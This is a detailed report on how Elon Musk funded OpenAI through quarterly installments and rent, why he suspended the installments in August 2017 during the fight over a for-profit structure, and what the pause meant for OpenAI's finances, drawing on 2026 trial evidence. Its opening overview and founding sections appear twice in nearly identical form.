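# Musk's installment funding of OpenAI and its suspension in 2017

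## How Musk paid for OpenAI, from the 2015 pledge to May 2017

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was an early backer of OpenAI, the artificial intelligence laboratory that later made ChatGPT. In 2016 and the first half of 2017, he directed $5 million to it about every three months and paid the rent on its office. In August 2017, during a dispute over whether OpenAI should set up a for-profit company and who would control it, he suspended the installments. On 20 September, he made further funding conditional on the other founders firmly committing to the nonprofit. The installments never resumed, but he continued to pay the rent until 2020.

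The suspension gave one donor influence over OpenAI's budget just as its founders were deciding what kind of organisation it would be. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business, and the stopped payments became evidence of what he had believed in 2017. Jurors decided in May 2026 that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury was advisory, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims.

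### The founding and the $1 billion

Altman, who then worked at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, brought the idea to Musk in May 2015, after discussing it with Brockman. In July the three had dinner with Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, and others, and discussed whether a new laboratory could keep up with DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent. This account comes from counterclaims OpenAI filed in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), so it is one party's version. According to the same filing, the founders first planned to attach the laboratory to Y Combinator. Musk asked for a larger role on the condition that the laboratory not operate under Y Combinator, and the others agreed.

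Judge Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed outline of events in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Its purpose was to fund AI research that would benefit the public, and the founders ruled out organizing it for anyone's private gain.

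According to OpenAI, Musk told the others that the nonprofit structure did not seem "optimal" and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. OpenAI's lawyers emphasized this at trial, since Musk's case rested on the claim that he gave because OpenAI was a nonprofit, but I would not read too much into the remark.

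## How Musk paid for OpenAI, from the 2015 pledge to May 2017

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was an early backer of OpenAI, the artificial intelligence laboratory that later made ChatGPT. In 2016 and the first half of 2017 he directed $5 million to it about every three months and paid the rent on its office. In August 2017, during a quarrel over whether OpenAI should set up a for-profit company and who would control it, he suspended the quarterly installments. On 20 September he made further funding conditional on the other founders firmly committing to the nonprofit. The installments never resumed, but he kept paying the rent until 2020.

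The suspension gave one donor influence over OpenAI's budget just as its founders were deciding what kind of organisation it would be. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business, and the stopped payments became evidence of what he had believed in 2017. Jurors decided in May 2026 that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

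### The founding and the $1 billion

Altman, who then worked at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, brought the idea to Musk in May 2015 after discussing it with Brockman. In July the three had dinner with Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, and others, and discussed whether a new laboratory could keep up with DeepMind, Google's AI company. OpenAI (2025) gave this account in counterclaims filed that April, so it is one party's version. According to the same filing, the founders first meant to attach the laboratory to Y Combinator. Musk asked for a larger role, provided the laboratory did not operate under Y Combinator, and the others agreed.

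Neither side disputes the outline of events in Judge Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Its purpose was to fund AI research and development that would benefit the public, and the founders ruled out organizing it for anyone's private gain.

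According to OpenAI, Musk did not think a nonprofit was the "optimal" structure and wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned him about such emails at trial because Musk's case rested on the claim that he had given money in order to support a nonprofit. But Musk wrote the emails before the founding and then paid for the nonprofit that the founders chose, which makes them weaker evidence against him.

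Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to OpenAI (2024), which published some of Musk's emails. Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he urged them to announce $1 billion. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) includes a fuller text of his message, in which he wrote "This is real" and then "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

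In its December 2015 launch post, OpenAI announced that its donors had "committed $1 billion", a phrase OpenAI (2025) quoted in its October motion for summary judgment. The post credited the sum to a group of funders and said OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Later accounts often describe this as a pledge by Musk alone. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), for instance, says the nonprofit announced that Musk had committed to give as much as $1 billion eventually.

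Musk had privately promised to cover whatever the other donors did not. He named no date for paying, so it is hard to say when he would have broken the promise. On the stand he accepted the figure but kept the qualifier "up to", testifying, "I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars" (The Verge, 2026). He gave about $38 million in cash. He argued that his reputation should count toward the total too, telling the court that "these things have value" (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers wrote in the counterclaims that he never came close to satisfying the commitment, and on cash alone they are plainly right.

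### How an installment travelled

Each of Musk's installments passed through another charity before reaching OpenAI. Jared Birchall, who runs Excession LLC, the family office that manages Musk's private affairs, helped him send the money. According to The Verge's courtroom updates, on a page headed by Lawler (2026), *Here’s how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up*, lawyers showed Birchall a summary of about 60 donations to OpenAI, and he testified that he had helped execute every one at Musk's direction.

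At first, Birchall sent Musk's money to YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator, because OpenAI did not yet have its own tax exemption under section 501(c)(3), the part of the US tax code that covers charities. YC.org served as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that takes in tax-deductible gifts on behalf of a new one. OpenAI told Musk to give this way, and YC.org assured him beforehand that it would be able to grant the funds on to OpenAI. Musk had wanted the laboratory kept clear of Y Combinator, but nobody seems to have minded the arrangement, which was temporary.

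Once OpenAI had its exemption, Musk switched to donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account inside a larger charity, the sponsoring organisation. The donor pays in, the sponsoring organisation becomes the legal owner, and the donor then recommends which charities should receive grants. From that point an installment took four steps:

1. Musk decided to give.
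2. Birchall's office moved the money into the fund.
3. Musk, as its adviser, recommended a grant to OpenAI.
4. Vanguard or Fidelity paid it.

The donor gives up control of the assets in return for a tax deduction. Under the federal statute, the sponsoring organisation owns and controls them, and the donor keeps only "advisory privileges", so the organisation may refuse his advice. In the order on FindLaw, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk's agreements with Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org made his contributions "unconditional and irrevocable" and allowed the recipients to use them only for charitable purposes. A fiscal sponsor must likewise keep control and discretion over the funds, and OpenAI cited a Treasury regulation that also requires the sponsor to choose the recipient independently of the donor.

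In return, the donor deducts the gift from his taxable income in the year he makes it. With a donor-advised fund, he gets the deduction that year even if the money doesn't reach a working charity until years later. OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that private foundations, including the Musk Foundation, must distribute a minimum amount to charity every year. They did so in a footnote that is partly redacted in the public version of their brief, so it is unclear how the requirement bears on these gifts.

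Musk gave up nearly all legal control over the money he donated. He could not take it back or require the fund to follow his wishes. In practice, YC.org and the funds followed his advice each time, and neither side could name an occasion when one of them had failed to pass his money on as directed. He could also withhold the next installment, or his recommendation, without anyone's permission. The loss of legal control mattered later, when OpenAI argued that he had therefore lost the right to sue.

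Chris Clark handled the paperwork for OpenAI. He sent Musk a document confirming the value of four Teslas that Musk had given, and he wrote an email about the pause in donations that jurors saw during Musk's testimony, according to updates by Lawler and colleagues. The cars show how loose the arrangements could be. Both sides had stipulated that Musk donated them to OpenAI, but he insisted on the stand that he had bought them at full price and given them to individual employees as a personal reward.

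### Five million a quarter, and the rent

The judge described the main gifts as $5 million per quarter "from 2016 to 2017". The payments cannot have run for two full years, because eight installments would come to $40 million, more than Musk gave in total. His total minus the rent is about $25 million, enough for five installments. Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* said the quarterly payments lasted "about one year", which is consistent with five installments. If the payments were evenly spaced and the last came in May 2017, the first came in the spring of 2016. This schedule is calculated from the totals rather than payment records, and some of the early gifts may have been larger or smaller.

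*Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) gives May 2017 as the end of the period in which Musk contributed his $38 million. That date is wrong for the whole sum, because the rent payments ran for three more years, but it makes sense for the last quarterly installment. The next one would have been due in August 2017, the month in which, OpenAI told the court, Musk had "ceased significant funding".

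Separately, Musk began paying the rent on OpenAI's San Francisco office in September 2016. He later testified that it cost him about $3 million a year, according to The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. He paid it monthly, which probably explains why Birchall's summary listed some 60 donations, only a handful of which were quarterly installments.

The installments came to $20 million a year, six or seven times the rent, and OpenAI could spend them on salaries and computing as well as a building. They also made Musk OpenAI's biggest financial backer by the 2017 negotiations, and he thought his share of any for-profit company should reflect that, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. At $20 million a year, the $1 billion pledge would have taken fifty years to pay.

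### No written agreement

No written agreement set this schedule or attached conditions to it, as Musk acknowledged when Savitt questioned him on 30 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reported the testimony. Musk said he had relied on his understanding of the mission and on a reading of the corporate charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he told the court. He also said he had not had a lawyer set terms for the donations.

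OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness to describe specific restrictions on the donations, and none did, according to a TechCrunch passage that Reece (2026) quoted. Those asked included Birchall and Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff. The lawyers also wrote that OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts listed no restricted gifts from the period, and that Musk had access to these records and did not object.

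Musk answered that his money still came with two terms, that OpenAI would stay open source and that it would stay a nonprofit. The judge thought the evidence for this was strong enough to put to a jury. But both terms came from OpenAI's founding papers, and OpenAI's lawyers replied that a charity's stated purposes apply to every gift it receives. The terms were not specific to Musk and did not mention $5 million or quarterly payments.

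OpenAI's lawyers called the installments "promised" in their October 2025 motion, but the founders had no signed schedule to hold Musk to in 2017. Musk also had no gift agreement to invoke when the founders began to talk about a for-profit company. A nonprofit-law professor told Fortune (2026) that such a donor ordinarily gives up the money once he donates it. Speaking as a donor who dislikes what the charity does next, the professor said, "my recourse is to stop donating to them." The exception is fraud, which Musk later alleged.

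### Shivon Zilis and the messages

Birchall handled the money. Much of the communication between Musk and the other founders went through Shivon Zilis, who had worked at an AI incubator and a venture capital firm. In OpenAI's early days, Brockman offered her the post of chief operating officer. She thought the post made little sense at an organisation without products, and she offered to advise OpenAI for ten hours a week without pay. She met Musk at OpenAI and went to work for him at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink, his brain-implant company. In August and September 2017, while the founders argued over OpenAI's structure, she often passed on to Musk and Teller what the others had told her. She gave this account in testimony covered by Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, and Musk agreed at trial that she had facilitated communication between him and OpenAI.

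Judge Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 order gets Zilis's title in those months partly wrong. In describing an email that Brockman sent Zilis in September 2017, the judge called her "an OpenAI board member and Musk employee". Zilis did work for Musk then, but she testified that she joined the board in 2020, at Altman's invitation, and served until 2023.

The same judge's earlier *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a different starting date. It repeats the complaint's statement that Zilis was a "member" of OpenAI from March 2019 to March 2023. The two dates may not conflict, since a member of a nonprofit corporation does not necessarily sit on its board. Either way, Zilis took up the position more than a year after Musk left the board in February 2018. When Brockman wrote to her in September 2017,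 she was an unpaid adviser to OpenAI who also worked for its largest donor.

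## The suspension, August to November 2017

### Why the founders wanted a company

The argument over OpenAI's structure began with the price of computing. On 12 June 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that researchers could now run a single experiment across hundreds of processors at once, so a laboratory needed a cluster ten to a hundred times larger than before to compete. He wanted ten times as many GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training, within a month or two. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the "least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a timestamped collection of the founders' messages.

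On 12 July Sutskever gave figures for the request. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. The total of $17 million to $18 million was almost a full year of Musk's installments. He expected hardware costs to grow exponentially after that, and guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, would take somewhat less than $10 billion in hardware.

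Musk was open to changing OpenAI's structure. Brockman texted Zilis on 13 July that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now", and added that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed running OpenAI as a research nonprofit until the end of 2017 and as a for-profit from 2018. Those messages are Exhibit 631 in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, according to a December post by OpenAI (2024) about the for-profit talks. That night Musk wrote to the other three founders that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

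### The money stops in August

The founders then had to settle who would own and run the company. Brockman testified that Altman discussed splitting the equity equally among the four of them. He said Musk rejected this and told them he could start another AI company the next day with one tweet (Lopatto 2026, The Verge).

Just after midnight on 28 August, Zilis sent Musk her notes on a weekend conversation with Brockman and Sutskever (Exhibit 152). She listed their concerns as seven open questions and stressed that she was not arguing for any of it. Their one non-negotiable condition was that no single person could have absolute control of AGI if the company created it, and that power had to spread out after the first two or three years, whatever happened to the other founders. They would accept Musk having more control if he gave more time, but not if he gave less. They also wanted to raise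 far more than $100 million initially, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much.

Zilis outlined terms that she thought would satisfy Brockman and Sutskever. Musk would have nearly full control if he worked five to ten hours a week, with an override for extreme cases, and the other two would each get somewhat more than a tenth of his stake. Musk replied seven minutes later: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company ..."

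Brockman also described a meeting in late August at which the others refused Musk control. Musk sat thinking for several minutes, said "I decline", and stormed around the table, according to *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. Brockman told jurors he thought Musk was going to hit him. TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) also attributes the quarrel to control, while Lopatto's notes attribute it to Musk's demand for a majority of the equity. On his way out, Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever when they would be leaving OpenAI. According to Brockman, he then said, "I will withhold funding until you decide what you are going to do."

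Brockman was a defendant recalling a conversation from almost nine years earlier, so his account needs support. Exhibit 662, which The Verge dates only to "later in August 2017", provides some for what he said about the money. In it, Birchall told Musk that he had "held off" on the usual $5 million and asked whether to keep doing so. Musk replied only "Yes", according to *How Elon Musk Squeezed OpenAI*.

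That article dates the halt to the spring of 2017, months before the negotiations. The date seems to be based on the last installment, which Musk paid in May, according to a deposition that Lopatto and Robertson (2026) described. But the next installment was not due until August, and Birchall's question makes little sense if Musk had stopped paying months earlier.

Birchall gave the reason for the hold in a second email. A payment "was ready to go out", he wrote, when he learned that Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever the funding would pause "until they came to terms on the right path moving forward". Field, Robertson and Lawler (2026) quote the email in The Verge's live trial notes, without its date or recipient. Birchall must have written it after Musk told the two men about the pause, and it probably concerns the August installment, so it most likely dates from late August or soon afterwards.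 OpenAI's lawyers showed it in court on 30 April 2026, going by The Verge's *We are now hearing about the pause in quarterly donations*. The day before, jurors had seen Chris Clark's email about the pause, but it adds little to the chronology because the trial notes give neither its date nor its wording.

Both accounts say that Musk's condition in August was that the others reach a decision. He did not ask them to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and he was then seeking a majority of a for-profit company. Agreeing on "the right path" could have meant accepting his offer, dropping the plan or leaving. But he had also just asked two of the founders when they were leaving, and a donor who expects the staff to leave has an ordinary reason to stop paying. The hold put pressure on them whatever his main motive was.

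### Three weeks of bargaining without the installment

The talks resumed in September with the $5 million still on hold. In texts on 4 September, Brockman and Zilis discussed a plan under which Musk would always have three board seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was larger. They also noted that he seemed "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 percent.

Later in September Birchall sent Musk a tidied version of Brockman and Sutskever's proposed cap table, the list of who would own what share (Exhibit 153). It gave Musk 51.20 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each, which left about 16 percent for employees. Each of the three would have held a stake a little over a fifth the size of Musk's, roughly double the floor in Zilis's August package. So by this point Brockman and Sutskever were themselves proposing a majority for Musk. In another exchange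 that month, about a cap table Brockman had sent him, Musk complained that they were "pushing too hard" (Exhibit 679).

Sutskever suggested a board on which Musk would have three seats and the other founders one each. Musk asked for four in an email on 13 September (Exhibit 686). He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He pictured a board of 12, or more likely 16. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25 percent of the votes, the least he was comfortable with. In testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), he said he wanted control at first to make sure things went "in the right direction", and expected the early period to last a year or two.

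Musk's control might have lasted much longer under the rules he proposed, which required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one. On a board of seven, any two directors could have blocked a newcomer, and Musk would have appointed four. He might well have let the board grow as he promised, but nobody could have forced him to.

The founders preferred a "B-corp", their name for a public benefit corporation, or a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Musk had never heard of one until Altman brought it up, according to notes of a September call. He warmed to it on the call and texted Zilis and others that they should "get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp" (Exhibit 691). On his instructions, Birchall registered one, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., on 15 September.

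The two sides later quoted that call very differently. Musk's lawyers wrote in a court filing that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". *The truth Elon left out* (OpenAI, 2026) includes more of the notes, in which Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is a B-corp or an ordinary corporation. He added that he would not shut the nonprofit down and that it should still exist "in some form". Musk's lawyers had presented a remark about changing the structure as a demand to keep it. In a January 2026 order, available on FindLaw, Judge Gonzalez Rogers similarly wrote that Musk insisted OpenAI "remain" philanthropic. The fuller notes support the weaker claim that he wanted the new company to serve a charitable purpose and the nonprofit to survive beside it.

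In September, Brockman wrote in his private journal that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things: our ability to choose" and "the economics", though he thought they might manage to overrule Musk on the first. He also asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

### 20 September, hour by hour

By 19 September Brockman and Sutskever had nearly agreed to the for-profit deal. At 2:08 the next afternoon Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter from them both, titled "Honest Thoughts" (Exhibit 158). They wrote that while considering their "final commitment" the day before, they had realized they were making a mistake. In the same sentence they mentioned a non-solicit, a promise not to recruit an organisation's staff after leaving it. The wording differs slightly between published copies, but a non-solicit was clearly part of the deal before Musk attached any condition to the nonprofit's money.

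They told Musk that they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But they objected that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that, yet he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge. He feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and they thought it foolish to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years keep them from pressing the point about control. They asked for all four founders to meet that day.

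Musk replied nine minutes later, at 2:17 (Exhibit 157). "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw," he began. He told them to "either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" and said he would no longer fund OpenAI "until you have made a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup", and he ended the email with "Discussions are over."

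At 3:08 he clarified, "this is not an ultimatum to accept what was discussed before." Those terms were no longer available. Altman answered at 9:17 the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" These times come from the copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* and match those in the email archive. OpenAI's December 2024 post gave 2:17 PM as the time of all three replies, which looks like a copying error, since the judge also placed Altman's answer on the following day.

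In his email, Musk seems to have wanted two things, for OpenAI to continue as a nonprofit and for these particular people to remain there. They could have met one demand without the other. People usually summarize the email as the first demand, and the choice in its second paragraph supports that. But Musk made his money conditional on a commitment "to stay", and in the same sentence he expressed his fear that they would use his donations to start a company of their own.

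Musk did not specify how long they had to stay, whether they had to sign anything, or who would judge whether a commitment was firm. He addressed the reply to Sutskever and only copied Altman, so it is unclear whether Altman had to commit too. He did not rule out a for-profit subsidiary later, or promise to pay the missed installment once the others agreed. He also overstated the suspension by writing "no longer fund," because he kept paying the rent.

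When Musk paused the installments in August, his own terms were still on offer, so the others could have hoped to restart the money by accepting them. The 3:08 message withdrew those terms. After that, they could get the installments back only by committing to the nonprofit, and Musk had not told them what a commitment would involve.

### Assurances in September, conditions in October

Zilis relayed Brockman and Sutskever's assurances to Musk. At 9:50 a.m. on 22 September, she wrote to him that the two men "would like to continue with the non-profit structure" and knew he would want a guarantee that they would not leave for another project. Musk answered "Ok" eleven minutes later. The quoted words come from Zilis's report to Musk, though Judge Gonzalez Rogers described the assurance as an email from Brockman to Zilis.

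Early that evening she passed on Altman's views (Exhibit 159). He was happy to keep the nonprofit and continue supporting it. He had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages "childish at times", and planned to step away for ten days to decide how much he wanted to work with them. By then almost everyone at OpenAI had heard that the for-profit was not happening. Altman also raised the possibility of a gift of perhaps $100 million from Holden Karnofsky, a leader in the effective altruism movement, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, though Karnofsky had not firmly committed.

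Musk testified that Brockman and Altman had quickly told him they were good with the nonprofit. That account is fair but incomplete. Zilis had told him that two of them still owed him a guarantee, so he knew on 22 September that he did not yet have the firm commitment he had asked for.

According to OpenAI's January 2026 post, Zilis spelled out the guarantee in early October, when she told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some period, and signing a non-solicit. OpenAI quoted no message setting out these terms, and it was defending a lawsuit when it described them. Still, the account fits the other evidence. The September letter already included the non-solicit, the promise not to quit is a natural reading of "commitment to stay", and Brockman testified at trial that he did not accept conditions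 Musk had put on further donations.

None of the three terms, as OpenAI reports them, would have required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit. Two of them would have made it harder for staff to leave. The extra board seats might have helped Musk block a conversion, but they would also have given him more say over everything else. The non-solicit is hard to reconcile with an email he sent that month to Ben Rapoport, a co-founder of Neuralink, saying he had "no problem" with Rapoport pitching jobs to people at OpenAI (Exhibit 719).

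OpenAI says Brockman and Sutskever considered the terms but never agreed to them. They doubted the nonprofit could raise enough money, and they worried about being stuck there while Musk set up a competitor without consequence. They asked Zilis whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible. She replied that he had told her it could be, but not for six to nine months. If that is accurate, Musk was asking them to commit to the nonprofit though he had not ruled out a for-profit himself. A few weeks later he called the collapse of the for-profit a happy accident, because it could never have raised enough money, and began pressing them to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

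### Brockman's notes of 6 November

By November the founders had to give Musk an answer, and Brockman wrote in his journal about what it should be. Musk's lawyers quoted the entry for 6 November to argue that the others were hiding their plans from him. OpenAI replied with longer excerpts that still had gaps.

Musk's filing quotes Brockman as writing, after a meeting with Sutskever, that the "conclusion is we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp". The longer text is more hesitant. Sutskever had said that his preferences were "not set in stone" and that he could be happy in a nonprofit. Altman had said that he cared most about the two of them being motivated, and that if the nonprofit would not make them happy, they should work out the B-corp. Brockman listed their options in order: a B-corp with an appropriate control structure, a nonprofit with lots of funding, and quitting to do their own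 thing. He also wrote that they preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. These lines soften the filing's quotation but don't contradict it, since the B-corp still came first.

The passage most relevant to Musk's condition is about the word "committed". Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The filing presents this as private worry about concealment. In OpenAI's excerpt, he immediately drafts what they should tell Musk instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". With that line restored, the passage reads as a decision not to make a promise he might break. It is also strong evidence that Musk still did not have the firm commitment he had requested seven weeks earlier, however he understood the September messages.

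Brockman also wrote that he could not see them turning the nonprofit into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". The filing describes the dishonesty as being about "still wanting to do the for profit", but omits the end of the sentence in the notes, "just without him". The missing words suggest that Musk's exclusion was part of the grievance, and they also make the plan sound worse. OpenAI maintains that Musk and his key staff knew about the preference for a B-corp, and that nobody falsely told him they had accepted terms. Both claims could be true, but "correctly" is still hard for OpenAI to explain, because it suggests Brockman thought the accusation would be fair.

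The founders met Musk around the same time, and Brockman noted that they told him "we wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". Musk doubted they could raise the money and grumbled about how much of the cash had come from him, but he was "super supportive of us trying". Brockman thought the meeting had gone as well as it could have. He then wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting to a B-corp without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". On the stand, he connected the line about stealing to discussions of removing Musk from the board, which fits a nearby note about Sutskever's moral qualms. But the line continues with converting to a B-corp, so his explanation covers only part of what he wrote. Within days he wrote that "maybe we should flip to a for profit".

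The founders had offered to try fundraising as a nonprofit but had not firmly committed to stay. Musk encouraged them but did not restart the installments. OpenAI says he might have resumed funding if they had accepted the October terms. Meanwhile, his office continued to deal with the Pioneer Building, where OpenAI had its office. An index of trial exhibits on Hugging Face lists emails among Birchall, Clark and Zilis between 22 and 29 November about quotes for security guards there.

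## What was withheld and what it did to OpenAI's finances, 2017 to 2020

### How much Musk gave

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, a third of it in rent. In the order on FindLaw, Judge Gonzalez Rogers put the rent at $12.7 million between September 2016 and September 2020, which leaves roughly $25 million for the quarterly installments. Musk paid just under $10 million of the rent after he resigned from the board in February 2018. He had probably given about $27 million by the end of May 2017, though Ortutay and some other reporters say he had given all $38 million by then.

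Musk's figures for his donations have fallen over time. *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’* (Mollman, 2023) reported his complaint in March 2023 that a nonprofit had become a for-profit company after he donated $100 million to it. That May he told CNBC that the amount was "some number on the order of $50 million", according to The Tribune's *Musk never donated 100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI*. In his suit, his lawyers put it at $44 million. On the stand in April 2026 he gave the figure as $38 million "in strict monetary terms", Bloomberg reported. The sworn figure is the most trustworthy, since it matches the judge's figure and he had good reason to give a higher one.

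In March 2024, OpenAI said it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Both statements are consistent with Musk having given $38 million. OpenAI's October 2025 motion put all contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, which would leave about $95 million from other donors. The $6 million difference between Musk's sworn figure and the one in his suit is harder to explain, because the four Teslas he bought for employees would account for only a small part of it.

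TechCrunch searched tax and state filings in 2023 and could trace only about $15 million to Musk, according to The Tribune. This much lower figure is a poor measure of how much he gave, because gifts made through donor-advised funds are hard to trace to the donor.

### How much he withheld

Musk never signed a schedule, so any figure for the money he withheld is an estimate that depends on how long he would have kept paying. If he had continued to give $5 million a quarter after May 2017, payments in August and November would have added $10 million. A third, in February 2018, would have brought that to $15 million by the time he left the board.

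Musk would almost certainly have made the August payment had he not suspended funding, because Birchall had it ready to send when Musk put it on hold. It is reasonable to guess that he would have made the November payment too. The February payment is less certain, since Musk was losing faith in OpenAI's prospects that winter and might well have stopped anyway. Extending the schedule to September 2020, when he made his last rent payment, gives 13 missed installments totalling $65 million, but few donors would keep paying $20 million a year to an organisation they had left and expected to fail.

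The suspension explains almost none of the shortfall in Musk's pledge. Measured against a flat $1 billion, he left $962 million unpaid. He had actually promised to cover whatever others did not, and by that measure the shortfall was about $867 million, the difference between $1 billion and everything OpenAI received through 2020. The three missed installments, $15 million in total, make up less than 2 percent of either sum.

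### The rent after the suspension

Musk kept paying the office rent throughout the dispute and for 31 months after he left the board. His payments also grew, from a little under $3 million in about the first 17 months to just under $10 million in those 31 months, or nearly $4 million a year.

Musk told jurors that after the others reassured him about the nonprofit, he went on to donate "over $10 million", according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. The rent from autumn 2017 onwards comes to a little over $10 million by itself. The installments had not resumed, though a listener could easily have thought so because he mentioned the $5 million quarterly gifts in the same passage.

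His last payment was on 14 September 2020. Clark had emailed Birchall that July, and the email became a trial exhibit, according to MLex's *OpenAI official emails Musk fixer in trial* (2026). In the same month as the last payment, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". The judge recorded no reason for the end of the rent, and it may have ended because a lease or an agreed term ran out.

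By then the building probably housed the for-profit arm that OpenAI had announced in March 2019. OpenAI moved its employees to the new company after the announcement, and the nonprofit reported only 11 employees for 2020. The nonprofit reported no rental income for 2017 or 2018, but it reported $1 million for 2019 and $515,000 for 2020, perhaps because it was charging the new company for space. Musk paid rent for 18 months after the announcement.

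### OpenAI's books

US charities report their finances each year to the Internal Revenue Service on Form 990. The revenue and spending figures below come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. The cash balances, which include savings, come from Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* and its pages for other years. The last column compares a $5 million installment with average quarterly spending that year.

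| Year | Revenue | Spending | Cash at year end | One installment as a share of a quarter's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $1.9 million | 178% |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $6.8 million | 70% |
| 2018 | $50.0 million | $51.5 million | $19.2 million | 39% |
| 2019 | $31.9 million | $3.3 million | $28.8 million | not comparable |

The 2019 spending figure is so low because the research and the staff had moved to the for-profit arm, whose costs are not included.

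Each missed $5 million installment would have covered about two months of OpenAI's spending in 2017. Wages came to $14.6 million that year, or $3.7 million a quarter, so one installment would have more than covered a quarter's payroll. By 2018 OpenAI had grown so much that $5 million would have lasted about five weeks.

### A short runway

Altman testified that the suspension left OpenAI in "a very tough position". He said the laboratory ran "on a shoestring", with only enough cash to operate for a very short time. The Verge reported his testimony in *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026).

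The tax filings support him. At the 2017 rate of spending, the $6.8 million OpenAI held at the end of the year would have lasted just under three months. Two more installments would have extended that to seven months.

Some of the $6.8 million was also borrowed. At the end of 2017, OpenAI owed $3,006,575 to one or more of its own officers, directors or key employees. Civic Intelligence lists the loan as an asset, but OpenAI's total liabilities only add up if it was a debt. The $6,575 above $3 million is presumably interest, which would take 80 days to accrue at 1 percent a year and less time at a higher rate. The loan therefore probably dates from October 2017 or later, after Musk had stopped paying. Without the loan, OpenAI would have had about seven weeks of cash.

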